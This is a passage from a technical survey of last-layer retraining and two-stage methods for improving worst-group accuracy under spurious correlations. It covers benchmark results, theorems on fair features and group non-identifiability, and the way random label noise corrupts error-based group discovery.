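The lowest achievable error is $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. The refitted model's error is 1.25 times this minimum if the core noise is half the spurious noise, and five times if the core noise is twice the spurious noise. A smaller multiplier would reduce the noise but also lose part of the signal, so it helps only when the core signal is weak.

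Ye and colleagues prove corresponding results for a two-layer linear network with many features. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting approaches at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the minimum as training continues, and hence less than twice the minimum. When the core noise is larger, the error in the long run is at least

$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{2\,\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\,\kappa$$

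times the minimum, where $\kappa$ is at most 1 and depends on the data and the learned weights. The proofs assume unlimited training data, and they give the new head ideal conditions: it minimises the expected error on data without the spurious correlation. A two-stage correction has to work with less.

To test the theory on real networks, Ye and colleagues built Dominoes images, with an object photograph (the core feature) in the top half and a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) in the bottom half. They flipped between 0% and 20% of the labels for each half, in 25 combinations. They then fitted new last layers to a pretrained ResNet-18 before and after it trained on the biased data, and compared the results. When the core feature had less label noise than the spurious one, training improved the refitted model's accuracy by up to 6.7 points. When it had more, training lowered accuracy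 by as much as 12 points, so refitting the last layer of the original pretrained network worked better.

On Waterbirds, with 5% spurious noise, training raised refitted worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without core noise but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. Training already reduced accuracy at 6% core noise. On CelebA, altered to have about 6% spurious noise, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never turned negative, even at 10% core noise. The direction of the effect fits the theory on all three datasets, but the exact threshold does not hold on CelebA. Flipped labels make class-based groups unreliable, so worst-group accuracy here is the lower of the accuracies for the two attribute values and is not comparable with the four-group figures elsewhere.

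These results are consistent with those of Izmailov and colleagues, since the standard version of Waterbirds has 5% spurious noise and, according to Ye and colleagues, no core noise.

The paper's namesake method keeps a quarter of the pretrained network's output features unchanged, selected without using the labels, and trains the rest normally. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, this raised worst-group accuracy after the last layer was refitted from 87.6% to 92.4%, but without core noise accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%. Developers have to apply the method while training the base model, so it cannot repair a finished network through its last layer alone.

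### Features that mix core and spurious signals

Medical images could easily violate the noise condition, because doctors may disagree about a diagnosis while an artefact in the image is unmistakable. Le and colleagues did not measure label noise in their skin lesion study, but they showed how the features themselves can go wrong. Coloured patches appeared in 46% of the benign training images but in no malignant ones, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images for refitting and testing.

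The refitted head set 96% of its weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues then examined maps of where individual neurons in the feature layer responded. Some neurons responded only to the lesion, and others mainly to the patch or the image border. The new head had dropped neurons of the second kind, but it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Because a head has a single weight for each neuron, it can't keep such a neuron's response to lesions without also keeping its response to patches.

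Accuracy still depended on the patch after refitting. For benign lesions, it was 95.8% with a patch and 77.7% without. Accuracy on malignant lesions was also higher with a patch (98.6%) than without (85.8%), which is odd if the head still treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from photographed ones and so reveal the class. The maps illustrate only a few images, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate. It remains unclear whether the fault lies in the features or in using logistic regression to choose among them.

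Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this kind of mixing and traced much of it to the averaging step just before a ResNet's head. At that point the network has a grid of responses for each feature, with one response per image region, and it averages each grid into a single number. In a Dominoes image, a grid may respond to the object in one region and to the digit in another. Individual positions usually reflected one or the other, but averaging combined them.

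Their measure compares how much a model's output changes when they replace the object with one from another image, and how much it changes when they replace the digit. The table gives the object's share of the total effect, averaged over images.

| Model | Share due to the object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New head on balanced data | 81.6% |
| New head with an extra layer before it | 83.0% |
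| New head and retrained final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New head and learned weighting of image regions | 95.2% |
| Network trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

Replacing the average over regions with a learned weighting nearly matched a network trained without the spurious correlation. The information was present in the network but no longer separable where a last-layer correction begins. The gains in accuracy were smaller, with minority-group accuracy rising by 1.2 to 4.0 points over deep feature reweighting across six benchmarks. On Coloured MNIST, where the colour and the digit occupy the same pixels, weighting the regions brought no clear improvement.

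### Changing more than the head

Adding a layer does not always add capacity. Sulaiman and Roy (2024), in *The Fairness Stitch*, insert a trainable linear layer $Z$ between the frozen features and the frozen old head, and train it on balanced data with a fairness penalty. They present the results as a challenge to last-layer fine-tuning. But with old head weights $W$ and constants $b$ and $c$, the new scores are

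$$W\big(Z\,\Phi(x) + c\big) + b \;=\; (WZ)\,\Phi(x) + (Wc + b)$$

The method is another linear head on the same features. A suitably fitted last layer could achieve anything the method achieves, so differences between the two come from how they are trained. On CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 80.0% for last-layer fine-tuning with the same fairness criterion. If blond men are the worst group in both cases, the difference amounts to two of the 180 blond men in the test set. The gap in equalized odds fell from 0.110 to 0.081. The paper gives no error bars for either comparison.

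Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, change the features themselves. While the whole network trains, they add a penalty on the distance between the average features of the two attribute values within each class:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0} \rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mu_{c,a}$ is the average feature vector of the examples in class $c$ with attribute value $a$. Computing these averages requires attribute labels for the training data.

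Frozen features that support a fairly good head can also support a very bad one. The most informative experiment fits a new head to frozen features using the original biased data. A ResNet-18 trained with group DRO on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head but 40.7% with the new one, about the same as the 40.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised the new head's worst-group accuracy to 64.1%. Heads fitted on balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% on the same kinds of frozen features.

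Deng and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the frozen features. Its accuracy was 92.5% with features from group DRO and 72.2% with features trained under the penalty. Always guessing "woman" would score 61%, the share of women in the test set, so even those features kept a good deal of information about gender. Predicting an attribute successfully shows only that a head could use it, so, as they point out, these results do not show that the original hair colour classifier used gender.

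A developer who corrects a network with last-layer retraining may undo the correction by later updating the network with ordinary training. In one study, worst-group accuracy for deep feature reweighting, a last-layer retraining method, fell from 80.6% to 43.7% after 30 more passes through the biased data.

### Why features cannot make every head fair

A more ambitious remedy would be to produce features on which every possible head is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that under a demanding definition of fairness, such features contain no information about the class if men and women differ in their base rates, here the proportion who are blond. The definition requires every head to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so the features must have the same distribution for men and women, both overall and within each class, respectively.

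The proof is short. Let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the proportions of women and men who are blond. The overall distribution of the features $z$ among women is a mixture of the distributions for blond and non-blond women, with weights $p_w$ and $1-p_w$, and likewise for men. If the distributions within each class are the same for both, subtracting the mixtures gives

$$P_w(z) - P_m(z) \;=\; (p_w - p_m)\,\big[P(z \mid \text{blond}) - P(z \mid \text{not blond})\big]$$

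Requiring equal overall distributions makes the left side zero. Since $p_w \ne p_m$, the bracket must also be zero. Blond and non-blond people then have identically distributed features, so no head can use those features to predict hair colour.

For approximately fair features, Matsui Smola and Smola derive a trade-off. Applied to yes-or-no predictions, it states that for both men and women

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_w - p_m|}$$

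where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, $\varepsilon$ is the gap between men and women in the rate of "blond" predictions, and $\rho$ is the larger of their gaps in TPR and FPR. In CelebA's training set, the base rates differ by about 22 points. A classifier with a difference of 0.9 between TPR and FPR must therefore have $\varepsilon + \rho$ of at least 0.20.

This theorem matters for last-layer corrections because it implies that, when base rates differ between groups, no informative set of frozen features can guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds for every head. The theorem does not rule out informative features that guarantee equalized odds alone. It also does not limit worst-group accuracy. If the features recorded each person's true hair colour, a head could reach 100% accuracy in every group and violate only demographic parity.

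### Testing whether the features are good enough

Features are good enough for a target $\tau$ if some head on them has a worst-group accuracy of at least $\tau$. A developer with group labels for some held-out data can test this by fitting a head on balanced groups, as in deep feature reweighting, and measuring its accuracy on each group with data not used to fit or choose it. If the head clearly meets the target, the features are good enough for that distribution, within sampling error. A failure is harder to interpret, because the head may have had too few examples or balancing may have missed the best weights. Comparisons on the same data can narrow down the cause.

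| Alternative to the balanced linear head | Likely explanation if it does clearly better |
|---|---|
| A small nonlinear head on the same features | The features contain the information, but not in a linear form |
| A head with learned weighting of image regions | Averaging over the image has mixed core and spurious signals |
| A linear head on the pretrained network, before training on the task | Training on the biased data has damaged the features |
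| A whole network trained with group labels | The earlier layers lack information that full retraining can recover |

If no alternative does better, the task may be noisy, or all the models may need more data from the smallest group. Testing how well the features predict the attribute cannot replace these comparisons. On CelebA, gender was over 90% predictable from features on which balanced heads reached a worst-group accuracy of around 80%.

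All of these tests need group labels. If the labelled set is large enough to fit a good balanced head, the developer can use that head as the correction. Without such a set, the developer does not know how good the features are or whether the first stage has found the right examples to reweight.

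## Finding the disadvantaged group without group labels

The first stage of a two-stage correction uses a model's errors to guess who belongs to a disadvantaged group. Methods differ in which model they use and how they turn its errors into weights. They all assume that the errors identify the disadvantaged group, but an example with two attributes shows that no method can rely on this assumption for every distribution.

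### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced the procedure that later last-layer methods adapted. It trains the whole network both times:

1. Train an identification model on the training set in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Put every training example that this model misclassifies into the error set.
3. Train a second network on the same data, with $\lambda$ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.

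A network trained for long enough fits almost every training example, so its error set is nearly empty. If training stops early, the network has ideally learned the easy shortcut and little else. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower when it trained for many fewer or many more.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a minority. It misclassifies 60% of the minority and 2% of everyone else.

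| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |
| In the error set | 300 | 190 | 490 |

The minority makes up 5% of the people but 61% of the error set, although 200 of its members are missing from the set. In general, if the minority is a share $\pi$ of the data and the model's error rates are $r$ in the minority and $s$ elsewhere, the minority's share of the error set is

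$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,s}$$

Rarer groups are harder to find. With the same error rates but only 100 people in the minority, the error set would contain 60 of them and 198 others, so the minority would make up 23% of the set.

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to inspect their error sets afterwards. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men. Their over-representation figures for each group imply roughly the following composition.

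| Group | Share of the training set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.9% | 9% |
| Blond women | 14% | 76% |
| Men, not blond | 41% | 13% |
| Women, not blond | 44% | under 1% |

Extra weight on this set therefore goes mostly to blond women, whose hair colour does follow the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, more than half of the error set were water birds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that such examples appear because blond people and water birds are the rarer classes. Removing the water birds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mixture of groups mattered much more than the individual images.

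### Choosing examples for a new last layer

SELF applies the idea to the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues score each held-out example $x$ by a cost $c$ that compares two outputs, and select the $n$ examples with the highest total:

$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n} \;\sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

They tried 20, 100 and 500 for $n$. Two of their four variants find mistakes by comparing the class label with the prediction of either the base model or an early-stopped copy. The other two find disagreements between the base model and a weakened version of it, either the early-stopped copy or the same network with some of its last-layer inputs randomly switched off. These two need class labels only for the examples they select.

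CivilComments shows why disagreement might work better. On that dataset, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so the early-stopped model was the less biased of the two, contrary to the premise of Just Train Twice. LaBonte and colleagues prove that disagreement can still single out the minority in a simple model. Let both networks compute a weighted sum of a core feature $\phi_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious feature $\phi_{\text{spu}}$, plus a term that is the same for both. Let $\beta$ and $\beta'$ be their weights on the spurious feature, and let the two weights in each network have the same total. Then their outputs differ by

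$$|\beta - \beta'| \cdot |\phi_{\text{core}}(x) - \phi_{\text{spu}}(x)|$$

The two features have opposite signs in a minority example, so the second factor is the sum of their sizes, while in a majority example the signs match and the factor is the difference. If each feature has the same size in both examples, the networks therefore disagree more on the minority example, whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. But the formula treats the two features alike, so we can use it to find examples where they conflict but not to tell which one is spurious.

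RAD instead trains a new biased model. Stromberg and colleagues fit a linear head with weights $\theta$ to the frozen features of the retraining set by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(x, y; \theta) \;+\; c\,\lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The second term is the $\ell_1$ penalty that deep feature reweighting also uses, but here it is meant to keep the head biased. Ideally, the few features the head retains indicate gender or background, so its mistakes fall mostly on the minority.

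If the penalty strength $c$ is too low, the biased head also learns to classify much of the minority correctly, and those people drop out of the error set. If $c$ is so high that only the constant term remains, the head predicts the more common class for everyone, and the error set is the entire rarer class.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting has no error set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the base model on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to refit its head. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the base model gives to the correct class of example $i$, the weight of that example is

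$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

The factor $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, which balances the classes. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.05$ gets about 37 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one.

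On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, quite close to equal shares. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close, because a blond man and a blond woman with the same $\hat p$ must get the same weight. If blond women outnumber blond men at every level of $\hat p$, they also get more weight in total, whatever the formula.

Most of the blond people a model misclassifies in CelebA are probably women, even though blond men are the disadvantaged group. In the results of Liu and colleagues, ordinary training misclassified 53% of blond men and 11% of blond women. At those rates, CelebA's training set would yield about 730 misclassified blond men and 2,500 misclassified blond women. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the most balanced weights it could from the base model's predictions and the class labels, but the weights still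 didn't balance the groups. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the predictions don't contain enough information to do so. Weights based on the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to 86%, compared with 82.0% for Qiu and colleagues' method.

### What the error set has to mean

Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage corrections assume a spurious correlation that makes the base model perform poorly on the minority groups of interest. These corrections therefore depend on the model's mistakes to identify the group the developer cares about.

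Using the biased model's errors to find the disadvantaged group can fail even if the model relies on a shortcut. A hair colour classifier might make most of its mistakes on people under coloured stage lights. A correction would then put more weight on concert photographs, and might leave the gap between blond men and blond women unchanged. A wrong class label can also put an example into the error set even when the model has classified the person correctly.

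A developer cannot determine from any statistic of the inputs and class labels whether gender or lighting is the attribute to protect. The following example proves this.

### One dataset, two possible groups

The example comes from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*. Two attributes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the class $Y$ each take the values 0 and 1, and the classes are equally common. The attributes match the class with these frequencies:

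| | $X_2 = Y$ | $X_2 \ne Y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = Y$ | 63.75% | 11.25% | 75% |
| $X_1 \ne Y$ | 21.25% | 3.75% | 25% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

Suppose $X_2$ is the protected attribute, so the four groups are the combinations of $Y$ and $X_2$. A classifier that predicts $X_1$ is right 75% of the time in every group, because $X_1$ matches $Y$ equally often whether or not $X_2$ does. A classifier that predicts $X_2$ is wrong about everyone in the two groups where $X_2 \ne Y$. If $X_1$ is the protected attribute, the two classifiers swap roles.

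| Rule | Worst-group accuracy if $X_2$ is protected | Worst-group accuracy if $X_1$ is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer $X_1$ | 75% | 0% |
| Answer $X_2$ | 0% | 85% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

In a two-stage correction, the most accurate base model outputs $X_2$, so it errs on the 15% of people for whom $X_2 \ne Y$. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$ on these people, $X_2$ no longer predicts the class in the reweighted data, and the new head outputs $X_1$. This raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 75% if $X_2$ is the protected attribute, but lowers it from 85% to 0% if $X_1$ is.

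No other rule can guarantee more than 50% in both cases. The argument for this uses a pool of 12,000 people from six of the groups. Each row of the table covers two groups, one for each class, and contributes the same number of people from both.

| People drawn from | Number | Both match $Y$ | Only $X_1$ matches | Only $X_2$ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with $X_2 \ne Y$ | 5,400 | 0 | 4,050 | 0 | 1,350 |
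| Groups with $X_2 = Y$ | 2,600 | 1,950 | 0 | 650 | 0 |
| Groups with $X_1 \ne Y$ | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,400 | 600 |
| Whole pool | 12,000 | 1,950 | 4,050 | 4,050 | 1,950 |

Among people in the pool with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, the class is 1 if both attributes match and 0 if neither does, and the totals for these two outcomes are equal. Among those with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, the class is 1 if only $X_1$ matches and 0 if only $X_2$ does, and those totals are equal too. The same holds for the other two combinations. The attributes therefore contain no information about the class within the pool, and every rule, including a randomized one, has an expected accuracy of exactly 50%. This is a weighted average of the rule's accuracies in the six groups, so at least one of them must be 50% or lower, which is no better than the 50% a coin toss achieves in every group.

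More data would not help. A method given only $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ receives the same data in both cases, so it produces each possible classifier with the same probability in both. Every classifier has a worst-group accuracy of at most 50% in at least one case, so the method fails with a probability of at least one half in one of them. Therefore, no such method can guarantee a worst-group accuracy above 50%, with a failure probability below one half, for a class of distributions and groups that includes both cases.

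The argument also applies to methods that retrain the whole network, but the result is worse for last-layer corrections. If the frozen features are the two attributes, every fixed linear head has a worst-group accuracy of zero in at least one of the two cases.

Knowing which attribute to protect would resolve the example, but that information must come from outside the data. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee for methods that lack it, but does not show how often their default guess is correct in practice.

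### Coloured digits and the ZIN theorem

Lin and colleagues asked a related question, whether an algorithm can find the features whose link to the class stays stable when the environment changes. They give two processes that produce identical data, with the frequencies in the table above, when two environments are mixed in equal parts. In the first process, $X_1$ helps determine the class, and $X_2$ matches the class 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, $X_2$ helps determine the class, and $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

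Lin and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem. For any such mixture with spurious features, another process produces the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features, including some that were spurious in the original. They conclude that, without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot use inputs and labels alone to distinguish stable features from spurious ones.

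To test this, they built two sets of coloured digits, with $X_1$ as the digit's shape and $X_2$ as its colour. The stable feature was shape in one set and colour in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the class only 10% of the time.

| Method | Told the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
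| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Learning from failure puts more weight on the examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Environment inference uses a biased model to split the data into two artificial environments, then looks for a predictor that works in both. It did well when shape was the stable feature, but when colour was stable, it was 62 points less accurate than ordinary training because it discarded colour. All these methods train whole networks, but the reversal resembles the one in the two-attribute example.

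Lin and colleagues show that extra information, such as the time or place of a photograph, can make the problem solvable if it meets two conditions. First, once the stable features are known, the extra information must not help predict the class any further. Second, for every spurious feature, it must allow some split of the data across which that feature's link to the class varies. An error set does not count as extra information, because an algorithm computes it from the inputs and labels.

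In one simulation, the spurious feature matched the class 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time stamps, their method reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, about the same as a method that knew the true environments (85.5%). Ordinary training reached 57.3% and environment inference 16.8%. However, the results depend on which additional information is used. For predicting smiling on CelebA without gender labels, worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one additional attribute, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven.

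### When the shortcut is as hard to learn as the real signal

The error set may fail to reveal the attribute that misleads the model, even when that is the attribute the developer cares about. An early-stopped model makes most of its mistakes on the minority only if it learns the spurious feature well before the core one.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied how hard the core and spurious features were to learn. Its artificial inputs were strings of $1$s and $-1$s, with one part of the string determining the core feature and another part the spurious one. In the first version, each feature was a parity, the product of several entries. A parity over more entries is much harder to learn, so with 4 entries for the spurious feature and 10 for the core feature, the network learned the spurious feature long before the core one. Just Train Twice and a similar method then identified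 the minority.

In the second version, both features were staircase functions, which depend on the sign of

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

A network can learn such a function one term at a time, and it learned parts of both features at the same time. The inferred minority then overlapped poorly with the real one. Their Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was below 0.5. A low score alone does not prove failure, since the error set in the worked example scores only 300/690, or 0.43. Giving the inferred minority more weight also did not improve worst-group accuracy, which is stronger evidence of failure. A set of Dominoes images with harder features gave similar results.

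The formula for the minority's share explains the effect. If the model in the worked example had partly learned both features, it might err on 30% of the minority and 10% of everyone else. The minority's share of the error set would then fall from 61% to 14%.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel also found that the spurious features in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. This makes the benchmarks unusually favourable to methods that use a model's mistakes to find the disadvantaged group. Real applications may be less favourable, but the experiments do not show how often.

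### How well the guess works on benchmarks

The methods substantially improve worst-group accuracy when class labels are correct. For comparison, the last row shows deep feature reweighting, which uses true group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
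| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

On chest X-rays, where the spurious attribute is the hospital the image came from, automatic feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0%, compared with 59.8% using true group labels. These results are hard to explain unless the assumption is at least roughly right on many benchmarks.

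But they do not all show that the first stage found the right group. In the row for random selection, LaBonte and colleagues picked held-out examples at random and balanced only the classes. This did nearly as well as early-stop disagreement on Waterbirds, where the held-out images already have balanced backgrounds within each class. On CelebA it was less than four points behind, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Only MultiNLI, of these three benchmarks, shows a fairly clear benefit from selecting examples by disagreement.

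On CivilComments, finding the worst groups did not help them. Selecting the base model's mistakes raised these groups' share of the data from 7% to 51%, but worst-group accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for random selection. The refitted head still classified fewer than 1% of the selected comments correctly, so those comments may have been too hard for any head using those features.

The benchmark results also depend on the group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose settings such as $\lambda$ by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than for ordinary training. The labelled set can be small, since 993 CelebA photographs were enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 82.2%, although such a sample would contain only about nine blond men. In the two-attribute example, a small labelled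 set would likewise show which attribute to protect, which can't be determined from the inputs and class labels alone.

### Group discovery in 2026

Newer methods try to find groups more precisely or without any group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds a network that branches like a tree. After each round of training, the examples the network classified correctly go to an "easy" branch and those it misclassified go to a "hard" one. The next round trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. The procedure also chooses the tree's depth without group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

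Garg and colleagues derive the worked example's formula for the minority's share of the mistakes, with an error rate of $1-\varepsilon$ in the minority and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the minority is 5% of the data, its share is 72%. They say the method fails to isolate the minority if the minority's features are also easy to learn.

In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the hard branch for blond people captured 73.3% of the blond men, but the easy branch kept only 74.2% of the blond women. If the remaining women all went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there by almost six to one, given the proportions in CelebA's training set. The researchers acknowledge this danger when classes are very unequal in size.

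*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer an example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the training data at the median of this margin, treats the two halves as environments, and trains the network to predict well in both. It then fits a new head on validation data with true group labels. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

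Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in the worse of the two inferred environments. The bound applies to the true groups only if each one has nearly the same distribution as one of the environments, which is very hard for a small group to meet. Water birds on land are 1.2% of the training images in Waterbirds, and each environment contains half the images, so they can make up at most 2.4% of either environment. If the images reveal which group they belong to, the total variation distance between this group and either environment is at least 0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound on an error rate can loosen by as much as this distance when it is applied to a different distribution. Even an error rate of zero in both environments would therefore guarantee almost nothing for water birds on land.

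## How wrong labels mislead the first stage

The first stage of a two-stage correction counts every disagreement between the biased model and the recorded class label as the model's mistake, even when the label is wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that when crowd workers relabelled two standard collections of small photographs, up to 40% of their labels were wrong. Those collections had 10 and 100 classes, so yes-or-no labels are probably more reliable. Still, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that 17% of the rechecked CelebA images labelled "grey hair" had the wrong label, as did 4% of those labelled "not grey hair".

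### Correct predictions in the error set

The error set contains the examples whose predictions differ from their labels, so in a task with two classes, a mislabelled photograph enters it exactly when the model predicts the true class. If the model predicts the wrong class, the prediction matches the incorrect label and the photograph stays out.

In the worked example from the previous section, a model misclassified 60% of a minority of 500 people and 2% of the other 9,500. Its error set contained 490 people, 61% of them from the minority. This section uses the same model but assumes that 10% of the labels have been flipped at random.

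| | People | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, correct label | 450 | 270 |
| Minority, wrong label | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone else, correct label | 8,550 | 171 |
| Everyone else, wrong label | 950 | 931 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,392 |

The error set has almost tripled in size, the minority's share has fallen to 21%, and 68% of the set is mislabelled. If 30% of the labels flip, the set grows to 3,196 people, of whom 8% belong to the minority and 89% are mislabelled.

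In general, if the model's true error rate in a group is $e$ and a share $p$ of the labels flips at random, the share of the group that enters the error set is

$$e(1-p) + (1-e)\,p \;=\; e + p\,(1-2e)$$

At $p = 10\%$, this share falls from 60% to 58% for the minority and rises from 2% to 11.6% for the majority. Most of the wrong labels in the error set come from the majority, because the model classifies the majority accurately.

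A noise-robust loss does not solve this problem. It limits the influence of any single example, so that the model does not learn the wrong labels. In the worked example the flips had no effect on the model, which is the best a robust loss could achieve, yet 68% of the error set was still mislabelled. A model that memorised the wrong labels would keep those examples out of the set, but it would probably memorise the minority's labels too. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying conflict, which is that methods for wrong labels assume low-loss examples are trustworthy, while methods for disadvantaged groups put more weight on high-loss examples.

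### Why accuracy can fall to zero

Contamination alone might be expected to make a correction useless, with accuracy about the same as before. The weights can make it much worse. Among the examples that the biased model classifies correctly, a share $p$ has wrong labels and gets the weight $\lambda$, while the rest have correct labels and get a weight of one. The wrong labels outweigh the correct ones when

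$$\lambda > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This threshold is 9 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 4 if 20% are. Above it, the new head can lower its loss by reversing the biased model's answers, including the correct ones. When the biased model is a linear head, as in RAD, the new head can reverse it just by changing the sign of every weight. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 20 to 40 for RAD on CelebA, all well above both thresholds.

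SELF has no such weight, but it refits the head only on the selected examples. The version that selects mistakes also takes the examples with the highest loss first, and these are likely to be mislabelled examples whose true class the model predicts confidently.

In the NeurIPS paper, Stromberg and colleagues tested both methods on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They flipped between 0% and 30% of the class labels, with every example equally likely to be flipped, and repeated the experiment with ten random draws. Oh and colleagues ran similar tests on methods that retrain the whole network. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

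| Method | Dataset | Labels flipped | Without flips | With flips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Waterbirds | 10% | 92.8% | 7.6% | Stromberg and colleagues |
| RAD | CelebA | 20% | 83.9% | 0% | Stromberg and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 20% | 84.6% | 6.0% | Oh and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA | 20% | 82.2% | 24.5% | Oh and colleagues |
| Learning from failure | CelebA | 10% | 78.8% | 8.0% | Oh and colleagues |
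| Ordinary training | Waterbirds | 20% | 68.7% | 64.9% | Oh and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | CelebA | 20% | 48.7% | 48.0% | Oh and colleagues |

Random flips barely changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, so in each of these cases the developer would have done better without the correction. Judging by their average accuracies, the corrected models seem to have learned to reverse their answers. With 20% of the labels flipped on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice classified only 13.5% of all test images correctly, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

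Unintentional noise also causes this damage. Oh and colleagues predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using laboratory measurements that vary with experimental conditions. On one of their two datasets, giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss raised the squared error in the worst group from 0.86 to 1.20, though results varied considerably between runs.

### A vote among neighbours

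Stromberg and colleagues use the frozen features to repair the labels before the first stage. For each example in the retraining set, their algorithm finds the $k$ examples with the most similar features and replaces the example's label with the one most of these neighbours have. RAD or SELF then runs on the new labels as usual.

They base the number of neighbours on a bound from *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016). A simplified case shows why the number matters. Suppose that all $k$ neighbours truly belong to the same class as the example, and that each label flips independently with probability $p < \tfrac12$. By a standard inequality for sums of independent variables,

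$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(1-2p)^2}{2}\right)$$

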